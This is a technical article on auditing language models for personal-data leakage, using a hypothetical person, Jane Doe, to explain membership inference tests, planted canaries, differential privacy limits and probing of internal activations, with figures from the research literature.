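Suppose Jane's profile ends "works nights at the clinic and keeps bees", and the model writes "works nights at the clinic near the station". With L set to 3, the coverage is 5/8, or 0.63, because the shared run is five words long and the profile's ending has eight. The auditor can compare the highest coverage among all the continuations with a threshold.

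The coverage attack had an AUC of 0.84 for GPT-4 and 0.83 for GPT-4o on a set of Wikipedia articles split by date. On a harder set, built from old and new versions of the same articles, the AUC fell to 0.57 and 0.55. Much of the earlier success therefore probably came from differences between old and new topics. The harder set may somewhat understate how well the attack works, since a new version can still contain sentences from the old one. Even so, an AUC of 0.55 is too close to guessing to support a claim about Jane's profile.

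### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning on a company's own records leaves a stronger trace, and the original model provides a natural reference. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compares the two models only at positions where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. At these positions, it divides the sum of all increases in the correct token's log-probability after fine-tuning by the sum of all decreases. Training on a text tends to raise the correct token's probability even when another token still ranks first.

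With GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, this attack caught 66.3% of members at a 1% false positive rate. On news articles, it caught 82.6% of members when fine-tuning adjusted all of GPT-2's parameters, but only 1.5% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead.

Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026), in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, used a similar idea on models fine-tuned on clinical notes. For Llama 3.2 1B, they identified 42.5% of the training notes in one dataset and 8.2% in another, again with a 1% false positive rate. So someone who suspects that a hospital trained a model on their notes has a better chance of finding out than Jane does with her web page, if they can get the token probabilities.

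### The dispute over proof

Jane might want to use a positive result in a complaint against a developer. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the result wouldn't be convincing evidence, because nobody can establish the test's false positive rate for a commercial model. That rate is how often the test would flag Jane's profile in models trained without it. Measuring the rate would require many comparison models, which outsiders can't build.

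In practice, auditors keep the one model they have and vary the text. They run the test on texts known to be absent from the training data (non-members) and count the false alarms. Zhang, Das and colleagues object to each source of non-members. Texts from after the training cutoff differ in date from the text being tested. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but they don't show how often the test gives false alarms on older pages, and the developer may have collected a given site long before the official cutoff.

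Unpublished drafts are an imperfect comparison, though they look more promising because the author could have published a different version. A finished text usually differs in quality from its drafts, and publication changes what other people write. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random and could equally have picked Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed the books from its training data, the model would assign the published text a higher probability than the Leo Osborne version, because many other pages discuss Harry Potter.

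Membership tests can also raise false alarms for texts that resemble the training data. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member, and they point out that an accused developer could use this to discredit an auditor in court. According to *What Really is a Member?* (2025), someone could plant texts online so that a test wrongly indicates that an honestly trained model was trained on a particular document.

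Zhang, Das and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a text was in the training data. An author can pick a string at random from a set, insert it before publication, and check how the model ranks it against the strings that weren't picked, which gives a known false positive rate. They can add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. Or they can get the model to recite a long, distinctive passage. It is too late to use the first two methods on a profile that has been online for years. Recitation can still work, although the model may have learned the passage from a copy rather than the original.

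One of several replies, *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026), treats training on a text like a medical treatment and estimates its average effect. When texts weren't randomly assigned to the training set, the method adjusts for measurable differences between members and non-members. For Pythia-12B, an open model trained on the Pile, this removed most of the apparent signal. The adjustment assumes that the measured features capture every relevant difference, and that any kind of text could have ended up in either group. A strict split by date breaks the second assumption, since a page written after the cutoff can't be a member. Because the method estimates averages over many texts, it can show that an attack is unreliable but can't determine whether a developer used Jane's profile.

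*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes limiting the share of errors in a list of suspected members instead of testing each text separately. Banaei and colleagues tried such a procedure on OLMo 2 with a 5% limit. When half of the candidates were members, the plain comparison with the original run identified none of the 4,832 members, and the standardised score identified 54. When at most 5% were members, even the standardised score identified almost none. The error limit holds only if the known non-members resemble the candidates, and whether they do is in dispute.

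### From one document to many

A more successful approach is to test many documents together. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes dataset inference, which combines weak signals from individual texts to test the whole set. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference attacks on language models work only when the auditor has multiple documents.

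Random differences between documents tend to cancel out in an average, while the effect of training remains. Let d be the average gain of inserted documents over their partners, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs roughly this many matched pairs:

pairs = ((1.64 + 0.84) / d)²

In the OLMo study, d was 0.71 with the original run as the reference, so 13 pairs were enough. With the version published before that training stage, d was 0.27 and the auditor needed 87 pairs.

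These numbers depend on well-matched non-members. If the match is poor, adding documents only makes a wrong answer look more certain. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers that the model had never seen with StackExchange posts, and the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

### From documents to a person

Pooling suits people who write a lot. The survey *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020) describes a test by Song and Shmatikov that could detect with very few queries whether a developer had used a particular person's texts to train a model. If Jane had a blog with hundreds of posts, an auditor could combine them in a similar way. The auditor would also need non-members, which are comparable posts that the developer couldn't have used. Jane's unpublished drafts would be an imperfect substitute.

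The developer may also have collected only some of the posts. If it used one in ten, the average gain falls to a tenth and the test needs about a hundred times as many pairs, more than 1,200 instead of 13. Dozens of her posts could then have been in the training data even if the test on the whole blog came back negative.

Other people write most of the text about a private individual. A colleague wrote Jane's newsletter profile, and Jane may not know about a race result or an old forum thread that mentions her. She can't test a page she has never seen, and a negative result for the newsletter doesn't show whether the other pages were in the training data. She also can't easily combine the pages she does find into one test, because a newsletter, a results table and a forum thread would each need their own matched non-members (similar texts known not to be in the training data).

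The Harry Potter problem affects Jane differently from an author who claims that the developer copied a specific page. Suppose the developer never used the newsletter, but the model assigns the profile a high probability because it trained on a local news story that quoted it. That result would be a false positive for the author, but it would still give Jane evidence that the developer used text about her. If the score is high because the model trained on similar profiles of other nurses, the result is a false positive for both of them.

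### A text can be a member without the model learning its facts

Even if we were certain that a text was in the training data, that wouldn't show that the model had learned Jane's job or phone number from it. Hayes and colleagues checked whether they could extract the 713 training texts among those their test scored highest. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would generate the next 50. The easiest text to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of generating those tokens at least once.

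The size of the effect in the OLMo study helps explain this. In the earlier example, a model without the newsletter gave "night shift nurse" a probability of 0.25% after "Jane Doe works as a". If each of the phrase's three tokens gained the average 2% from one appearance, its probability would rise to about 0.27%. "High school teacher", at 4%, would still be far more likely. Some tokens gain much more than the average, but a membership score doesn't show which ones. The same score could come from the newsletter's layout, standard greeting or phone number.

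An auditor with white-box access and a good reference model can calculate the gain for the phone number's tokens alone. This is closer to what Jane wants to know, but it is much noisier because it uses only a handful of tokens. She would still need the comparison with other numbers in the same format.

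## Bounding leakage with planted strings and differential privacy

Membership tests on Jane's profile lack a fair comparison, because nobody decided at random whether the profile would go into the training data. A developer can create a fair comparison by planting made-up strings, called canaries. Carlini and colleagues introduced this test for language models in 2019. It has four steps:

1. Draw random strings, say 1,000, from the same source.
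2. Choose half of them at random and insert those into the training data.
3. Train the model.
4. Check whether the model finds the inserted strings more likely than the ones left out.

As with Hubble's randomly inserted biographies, a consistent preference for the inserted strings must come from training. A model could predict some of the biographies' details from general patterns, but it can't predict a random string that way.

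### Exposure

Exposure measures how strongly a model prefers one canary to the alternatives. In one experiment in *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (2021), researchers planted the sentence "My ID is 341752" ten times. An auditor can put every other six-digit number into the same sentence, rank all the versions from most to least likely, and calculate:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted number)

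There are a million six-digit numbers, so the result depends on the rank like this:

| Rank of 341752 | Exposure | Chance of ranking this high by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 500,000 | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |

Each extra point of exposure halves the share of candidates that rank at least as high as the canary. To save computation, an auditor can rank the canary against a smaller set of unused strings, as in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023). With 999 unused strings, exposure can't go above 10, even if the model recites the canary every time.

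### Better canaries reveal more leakage

Developers have often planted strings of random tokens, known as canaries, and concluded that their models memorise little. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that such canaries are a poor guide to worst-case leakage, because extraction attacks find whatever a model memorised most easily. They fine-tuned ten models on conversations in which people describe themselves. Each canary was ordinary text followed by a single secret token, and each inserted canary appeared about once in training.

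They compared secret tokens that were random, rare in the training data, unlikely to follow the token before them, or newly added to the model's vocabulary for the test. The table shows the share of inserted canaries that a simple loss test caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Model and training | Random token | Rare token | Rare pair | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, trained to predict only the secret | 4.2% | 15.0% | 19.2% | 49.6% |
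| Llama 3.2 1B, trained to predict only the secret | 44.2% | 49.6% | 52.4% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, trained to predict the whole text | 0.8% | 8.0% | 10.0% | 13.2% |

For the Qwen model, changing the canary raised the detection rate from 4.2% to 49.6%. New tokens did worse than random ones on Llama, although a higher learning rate nearly doubled their detection rate, to 54.6%. Detection was much harder in the last row, the setting closest to ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns to predict every token.

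New tokens are easy to detect because a model stores a separate vector for each token in its vocabulary. If a token appears in only one canary, training on that canary changes its vector in a way that nothing else does. Jane's phone number consists of ordinary digits, so a new-token canary doesn't show how easily a model would memorise it. In a pretraining experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), the easiest signal to detect was random noise in the word vectors, which is even less realistic because nobody could publish it on a web page.

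Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, tried to make canaries that are both realistic and easy to memorise. They asked a language model to write texts like the Enron emails in the fine-tuning data, and raised the randomness of its word choices. When they fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, these canaries were easier to detect and reconstruct than earlier kinds. Because the texts are invented, a developer can also plant one many times to see how repetition affects leakage without putting anyone's real data at greater risk.

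### What differential privacy guarantees

A canary test measures leakage after training. Differential privacy limits it in advance. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one unit of data, and any set S of possible models:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from randomness in training. A smaller ε means one unit of data makes less difference to the resulting model, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

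Developers usually achieve this with a method called DP-SGD. At each step of ordinary training, the software calculates how each text would change the parameters and averages these changes. DP-SGD first shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, then adds random noise to the total. The noise largely hides what any single text contributed.

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership tests. Let D include Jane's profile, let D′ be the same data without it, and let S be all the models for which a test says that the profile was in the training data. Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the test's true positive rate and Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is its false positive rate, so:

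true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.39, so any possible test with a 1% false positive rate can detect the profile with a probability of at most 7.4% plus δ. A positive result can multiply the odds that the profile was in the training data by at most 7.4. At most 88% of positive results would be right if half of all candidate texts were in the training data, and at most 7% if only one in 100 were.

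The same limit applies to extraction. If a model trained without the profile has a one in a million chance of producing Jane's phone number, training with the profile can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a million, plus δ. If an attacker sends 256 queries, the limit applies to the chance that any of them succeeds. Differential privacy limits only how much the profile adds to what the model could already predict. If a model trained without the profile identifies Jane as a woman 97% of the time, a differentially private model trained with it can do the same.

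### Checking the guarantee

Auditors can also use the inequality in reverse. Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyGuard*, describe a toolkit from Meta that converts measured error rates into a lower limit on ε:

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

If we ignore δ, the 4.2% for random canaries on the Qwen model gives an ε of at least 1.4, and the 49.6% for new tokens gives at least 3.9. These figures are rough because 1% of the 500 canaries left out is only five false alarms, so a proper audit needs a confidence interval.

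Panda and colleagues ran such an audit on GPT-2 models they had fine-tuned with a proven ε of 4. They drew 1,000 canaries, inserted half and made 100 guesses about which ones they had inserted. With their best canaries, they could say with 99% confidence that ε was at least about 1, while random canaries gave a lower limit of zero.

At a 1% false positive rate, an ε of 1 allows a true positive rate of at most 2.7%, while an ε of 4 allows up to 55%, so the audit leaves a lot of uncertainty. It could not have confirmed an ε of 4, because even 100 correct guesses would have shown only that ε was at least 3. Training also used each canary about 100 times. When it used each one about once, the audit detected nothing.

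### Random strings that are already there

Planting canaries requires control over the training data, so an auditor can't use this method on a finished model. But web pages already contain random strings, such as shortened links, cryptocurrency addresses and hashes, which are codes that software calculates from files. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) use these strings as canaries in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*. Since the format of each type is known, an auditor can generate any number of strings that could just as easily have appeared on the page. These serve as non-members for a fair comparison, which ordinary membership tests lack.

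The auditor mixes each real string with c − 1 generated ones and checks whether the model ranks the real one first. If swapping one string for another is subject to a guarantee with δ = 0, the chance of this is at most:

e^ε / (c − 1 + e^ε)

With 32 candidates and an ε of 2, a real string has at most a 19% chance of ranking first, compared with 3% by luck. Rossi and colleagues audited models with 197 real strings. We would expect about six of these to rank first by luck, and at most about 38 on average if ε really is 2. If 80 ranked first, the claimed guarantee would almost certainly be false.

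For these audits they fine-tuned small Pythia models with differential privacy, training on each string 20 times, so the results don't show how well the method works after a single pass in pretraining. They also tested whether ordinary pretrained models had been trained on particular datasets, using 100 real strings from each dataset and 127 generated alternatives per string. The test identified every tested dataset that was in the training data of three Pythia models and OLMo 7B, and had no false positives on the held-out sets.

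The generated strings have to match the format of the real ones exactly. If the real hashes are in lower case and the generated ones are in upper case, the test can wrongly flag data the model was not trained on.

If the newsletter page about Jane happens to contain a shortened link with a random ending, an auditor could rank it against 127 alternatives. The link would rank first by chance less than 1% of the time. But a high rank could also come from another page with the same link.

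### Audits with no training run

Most pages contain no planted string. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method for auditing a finished model with ordinary texts, some known to be in its training data and some known not to be. As in the benchmarks split by date, the two groups usually differ in ways unrelated to the model.

To correct for this, the auditor trains a separate classifier to estimate a propensity score, the probability that a text is a member judging only by its contents. Suppose the score for an old web page is 0.8. The odds are already 4 to 1 that it was in the training data, so a correct guess is little evidence about the model. The method therefore discards many such guesses at random. The version the researchers used in their experiments keeps a guess at these odds no more than a quarter of the time, but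 keeps every guess for texts with a score of 0.5.

The result is valid only under several assumptions:

- The auditor knows for certain which texts were in the training data.
- The texts in each group are independent samples, which emails from the same thread would not be.
- The two groups overlap, so that similar texts occur in both.
- The propensity scores don't understate how much the contents give away.

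Nobody can prove the last assumption, though a critic can disprove it by building a better classifier.

The researchers tested GPT-2 after up to 150 passes over a set of Wikipedia articles, using machine-written text as non-members. They measured leakage with μ, an alternative to ε that compares detecting a text to telling apart two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. Without the correction, μ appeared to be at least 1.86, enough for a test to catch about 32% of members at a 1% false positive rate. With the most cautious correction, it was at least 0.67, or about 5% of members at the same rate, so most of the apparent leakage was not evidence about the model.

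The classifier could tell the Enron emails from a separate collection of spam almost perfectly. The corrected lower limit was zero, so the audit could establish nothing.

### VaultGemma protects sequences

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes an open one-billion-parameter Google model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the 7.4% limit applies to it. The unit of data is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The developers split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. They also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units.

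The privacy unit matters as much as ε. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) points out that the same ε gives substantially different protection for sequences of 32 and 128 tokens. In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that many sequences support.

Suppose that Jane appears in k sequences. Removing them one at a time applies the inequality k times, which gives:

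true positive rate ≤ e^(kε) × false positive rate + δ × (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

A true positive here means correctly detecting that the whole group was in the training data. The last column applies the same limit to a phone number that a model trained without those sequences would produce once in a million attempts.

| Sequences about Jane | e^(kε) for ε = 2 | Detection limit at 1% false positives | Limit for the phone number |
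|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 0.0007% |
| 2 | 55 | 55% | 0.005% |
| 3 | 403 | No useful limit | 0.04% |
| 7 | 1.2 million | No useful limit | No useful limit |
| 10 | 485 million | No useful limit | No useful limit |

With ten sequences, the formula puts the true positive rate below 485 million per cent, which rules out nothing because no rate can exceed 100 per cent. Even one newsletter page could count as seven sequences if the developers had sampled it seven times.

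VaultGemma doesn't necessarily leak the details of anyone who appears ten times. The table uses only the published ε and δ, and a calculation based on the exact training settings might give a tighter limit. Experiments also suggest that private training can prevent a model from learning facts repeated far too often for this formula to give a useful limit. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on invented facts. With an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even those it saw 60 times in each of 15 passes. VaultGemma's developers tested about a million training samples and found no case where the model continued one with an exact or near copy of the next 50 tokens. That test could miss a phone number that the model produces in a sentence different from the one in the training data.

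### Protecting a person

A developer can make the privacy unit a person. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) defines two datasets as neighbours if they differ by all of one user's data. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) compares two ways to provide user-level privacy in fine-tuning. One uses the group calculation above, and the other limits each user's total contribution during training.

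This works for services like messaging apps, where every text belongs to an account, but someone else wrote Jane's newsletter profile. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that removing everything a person wrote still leaves what other people wrote about them. To protect Jane, a developer would have to find every sequence about her, including any that call her only "the night nurse". A staff list with forty names would have to be counted under all forty people.

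Private training also makes models less accurate. VaultGemma scored 11% on a set of trivia questions, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a similar model trained without differential privacy. Ramesh and colleagues found that private models often state something false where they failed to learn a fact, so a model that never learned Jane's job may still state the wrong one.

In September 2026, Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their privately pretrained model. Sinha (2026) gave a talk in June, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, on privately fine-tuning Gemma models on a company's own data. Private fine-tuning protects the company's records, but not anything that an ordinary model memorised in pretraining.

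### What a regulator can learn

A regulator can use these tests to check a provider's claims. If a provider claims an ε of 2 and a valid audit shows that it is at least 3, then the calculation or the software is wrong. Passing an audit doesn't prove the claim, because a weak audit can miss leakage. A provider could make its model look safer by choosing random canaries over ones that are easier to memorise. It would be better for the regulator to choose the type of canary and draw the strings itself. It should also keep the unused strings secret until training ends, because a provider that had them could train on them too and hide the difference between the two sets.

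The regulator also needs to know the unit of data, how many times the developer sampled each document, and how often each canary appeared. Without those details, it can't tell what an ε of 2 protects or compare one provider's canary results with another's.

Like Hubble's biographies, canaries measure an average, so they give Jane only indirect evidence. A test might show that a model memorises 1% of strings that appear once and 60% of those that appear 16 times, but she doesn't know how many copies of her phone number were in the training data. The canary results could be the same if the developer had never collected the newsletter.

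The differential privacy guarantee applies to Jane's profile because it covers every training sequence. If only one sequence mentions her, the guarantee limits how much that sequence can affect the model's answers about her. She can't learn from the guarantee whether the sequence was in the training data, or whether the model gives out her phone number when asked.

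## Reading personal attributes from a model's internal activations

An auditor with white-box access can look for Jane Doe's job in the activations a model computes as it processes her name. Auditors usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict an attribute from activations. They can run this test even if the model refuses to answer questions about Jane, because it computes activations for her name before it produces any answer. Neither canaries nor a privacy guarantee can show whether a finished model has learned her job.

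### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a vector for every token. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each vector. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model has learned which people work in healthcare. The test has five steps:

1. Find 1,200 people whose occupations the auditor knows, half of them in healthcare.
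2. Put each name into the same short sentence and record one layer's vector at the last token of the name.
3. Train a classifier on 600 of these people.
4. Repeat this for every layer and use another 100 people to choose the best one.
5. Test the chosen classifier on the remaining 500.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

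p(healthcare | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the vector of activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Suppose the vector had only three numbers, and Jane's were (1.2, −0.5, 0.8). With weights of (1.5, 0.4, −0.3) and a constant of −0.6, the total is 0.76, and the probe gives a probability of 68% that she works in healthcare.

A high score on the last 500 people shows that the activations contain information about the attribute that a weighted sum can pick up. It doesn't show that the information came from text about those people. It also doesn't show that the model uses the information when it writes, as *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) points out, citing a review by Yonatan Belinkov.

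### Controls

The test has to use people the probe has not been trained on, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any set of labels for a few hundred people. This may not be enough. If the training group contains twenty nurses called Jane, the probe can learn to associate that name with nursing and predict that Jane Doe is a nurse from her first name alone. A stricter test also excludes people who share a first name or surname with anyone in the training group.

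A control task measures how much a probe can achieve by memorising. The auditor could toss a coin for each first name, label all the Janes "heads" and all the Marys "tails", and train a second probe to predict these labels. This probe can succeed on new Janes only by memorising the label for each first name. The difference between the original probe's score and the control probe's score is called selectivity. If the healthcare probe scores 80% and the control probe scores 77%, memorised names could explain most of the result. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) credits this method to Hewitt and Liang. It also compares the activations produced by a description with those for the target name and for matched control names, so it doesn't rely on a trained probe alone. An auditor could similarly check whether "the night nurse at the clinic" produces activations closer to those for Jane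 Doe than to those for other Janes.

As in the LMP2 tests, the auditor uses invented names to measure how much can be guessed without any text about the person. For each of the 500 real people in the test, the auditor invents a counterpart with the same first name and label but a new surname of similar origin. Jane Doe's counterpart might be Jane Dorran, also labelled as a healthcare worker.

Suppose the probe scores 80% on the real people and 74% on the invented ones. Random guessing would score 50%, so clues in names account for 24 of the 30 percentage points above chance. Let r be the share of real people whose occupation the model has learned. If the probe always gets these people right and does as well on everyone else as on the invented names, then:

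0.80 = r + (1 − r) × 0.74, so r ≈ 0.23

On these assumptions, the model has learned the occupations of about 23% of the real people, and about 29% of the probe's correct answers reflect what the model learned about the person. If the probe gets Jane's occupation right, she still can't tell whether the model had learned it.

The six-point gap is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 11 points with 500 names in each group, and would include zero with only 200.

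The gap could also come from how the model splits names into tokens. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) found that names with similar demographic associations can have unequal support in a model's vocabulary, and that this difference remains visible inside the model. If "Doe" is one token and "Dorran" is three, the probe may do worse on the invented name for that reason alone. The auditor should match the names by number of tokens as well as by origin.

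### Does the model use the information?

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on information in its activations by changing the activations and seeing whether the answer changes. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) describes such a test with countries and continents. The researchers located the part of the activations that links Kenya to Africa, then deleted it or transferred it between prompts. They kept the question the same but varied the form of the answer, which could be "Africa", "African" or an arbitrary code such as "dax". The answers depended on this part of the activations in the later layers. A change measured with continent names also worked for adjectives, but not for arbitrary codes.

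For Jane, an auditor could remove the direction that the probe uses:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here v is the probe's weight vector, rescaled to a length of 1. Suppose removing the direction v lowers the probability of "nurse" from 3% to 0.5%, while removing a random direction leaves it at 3%. The model then relies on something along v to produce "nurse". But "nurse" could still be a guess, since a model can use associations with the name "Jane" in the same way as a memory of the newsletter.

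### When a fact isn't attached to the name

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) ruled out such guesses by inventing 100,000 people and choosing their birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers at random, so that the names gave no clue to these details. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of these people, then used nearly linear probes to find where in each biography a detail could first be read from the activations.

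When each person had one biography with the facts in a fixed order, a probe placed just before the first fact predicted the employer correctly about 2% of the time, compared with 1.5% for always guessing the most common employer. Accuracy rose to almost 100% only at the word immediately before the employer's name. The model could recite the biography, but it had linked the employer to the preceding text rather than to the person's name.

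When each person had five differently worded biographies with the facts shuffled, the probe identified the employer almost perfectly before any facts had appeared. The researchers also fine-tuned each model on questions about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half. Models trained with one biography per person answered 9.7% correctly, compared with 96.6% for those trained with five.

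If the newsletter is the only page about Jane, a probe at her name might therefore find nothing even though the model can complete the page. An auditor who has the newsletter should also probe at later points in its text. Pages about other people may also matter. Allen-Zhu and Li found that adding varied biographies for some people, whom they call celebrities, improved answers about people who had only one. The web contains many such celebrities, which could help a model attach Jane's job to her name. However, the models in the study saw the same biographies hundreds of times, so the results don't show what happens when a model sees one newsletter once.

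### Ranking answers from the inside

An auditor who already knows Jane's job can give the model a question together with a possible answer and use a probe to score whether the answer is right. *Inside-Out* used this method to compare what models encode with what they say. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

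A model has full knowledge of a fact, according to a given score, if K is 1. The full definition averages K over every phrasing of the question, but the experiment used only one to save computation.

An external score uses only the probabilities behind a model's output, while an internal score can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score. In one example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The list of answers contained two right ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

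| Score | Type | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | External | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | External | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is right | External | 5 of 8 |
| Linear probe | Internal | 8 of 8 |

The main test covered Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. The probe gave a higher K than the best external score for all 12 combinations of model and question type. The 40% average gap is relative, equivalent to a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70.

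An audit that only reads outputs can therefore miss a lot of what a model has learned. Drawing more samples only partly solves this. Average accuracy was 21.2% when the model always chose the most probable token and 23.7% when the probe picked the best of 1,000 sampled answers. Adding the true answer to the samples whenever it was missing raised accuracy to 32.0%. Jane has this advantage because she can add "nurse" to the list herself.

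An auditor may be able to run a weaker version of the test without seeing the activations. The probability the model assigned to "True" was the best external score in every setting, and some chat services report probabilities for the tokens they generate. The auditor could ask whether Jane Doe is a nurse, repeat the question with other jobs, and compare the probabilities of "True".

A high K can come from guessing as well as recall, since a probe might rank "nurse" above "philosopher" because there are more nurses. To tell them apart, the auditor would need to rank the same jobs for other women called Jane. Hidden knowledge isn't an immediate leak, but further training can bring it out, as it did with DeepSeek-V3.1's Enron addresses.

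### Probes can fail on new material

*Inside-Out* trained and tested its probes on the same four kinds of question. Other research suggests that they might do much worse on different kinds. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis et al., 2025) repeated a well-known experiment in which Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to recognise true statements from a model's activations. Many of the false statements were easy to spot, such as one about zebras flying.

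For the model OPT-6.7B, a probe at layer 20 correctly classified statements as true or false about 71% of the time when their topic had been left out of the probe's training. On sentences that OPT had written itself, accuracy at the same layer fell to 60%. Layer 28 was less accurate than layer 20 on the first test but more accurate on the second, at 64%. An auditor who chose a layer using simple sentences about famous people could therefore pick the wrong one for a private individual.

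*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found that probes trained on different tasks relied on largely different directions and did not transfer reliably between tasks. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) cites a probe that failed on negated versions of its own training statements. If a probe has learned to classify "Jane is a nurse" as true but does not classify "Jane is not a nurse" as false, it may be responding to familiar wording.

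Some results on whether probes work beyond their training data are more encouraging. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a broad exam, than probes trained on MMLU itself. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports mixed results for Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on five kinds of true and false statements worked well on one another's data. But a probe trained on one form of lying had an AUC of about 0.28 on the other statements, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one.

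The model may therefore contain a general signal of truth that a narrowly trained probe misses. If a probe trained on authors and record labels gives "nurse" a low score for Jane, the model may not have learned her job, or the probe may not work for people like her. To tell which, the auditor would need to test the probe on other private individuals whose jobs the model has definitely learned.

### Detecting a type of detail

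Much of the research on personal data inside models looks for activity associated with a type of data, such as phone numbers, rather than with one person's attributes. Suppose a group of neurons becomes active whenever a model is about to write a phone number, whether it is Jane's number, the same number with two digits swapped, or a stranger's. An auditor could use these neurons to detect that the model is producing a phone number, but not to find out what Jane's number is.

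In *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) searched for neurons (single units in the network) that models need to reproduce personal details. Their software learned which neurons to switch off to make the personal details less likely, while preserving the model's predictions of other text and switching off as few neurons as possible. They tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters on the Enron emails and on cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

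| Model and data | Accuracy on personal details, before → after | Accuracy on other text, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 125M, Enron | 45.8% → 5.6% | 55.6% → 52.4% |
| 1.3B, Enron | 52.2% → 17.7% | 67.1% → 63.2% |
| 125M, court cases | 31.9% → 18.1% | 59.1% → 50.2% |
| 1.3B, court cases | 63.3% → 20.0% | 80.0% → 74.7% |

In the court cases, the researchers had to switch off about 3.5% of the neurons to bring accuracy on personal details close to zero. Accuracy on other text began to fall once they had switched off 2%. These neurons were spread across all layers.

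These neurons mostly handled categories of detail. Two separate sets of dates shared many of the same neurons, while different categories shared fewer. In one example, the model still described an event from a court case after the change but wrote "the" where a name should have been. The model seems to have lost much of its ability to produce names in that position, so the example isn't evidence that the researchers had found its memory of one person.

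Some of these neurons may work across languages. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (2025) separates neurons that contribute to leakage in every language tested from those that do so only in particular languages. An auditor who tested only English prompts could miss those specific to other languages.

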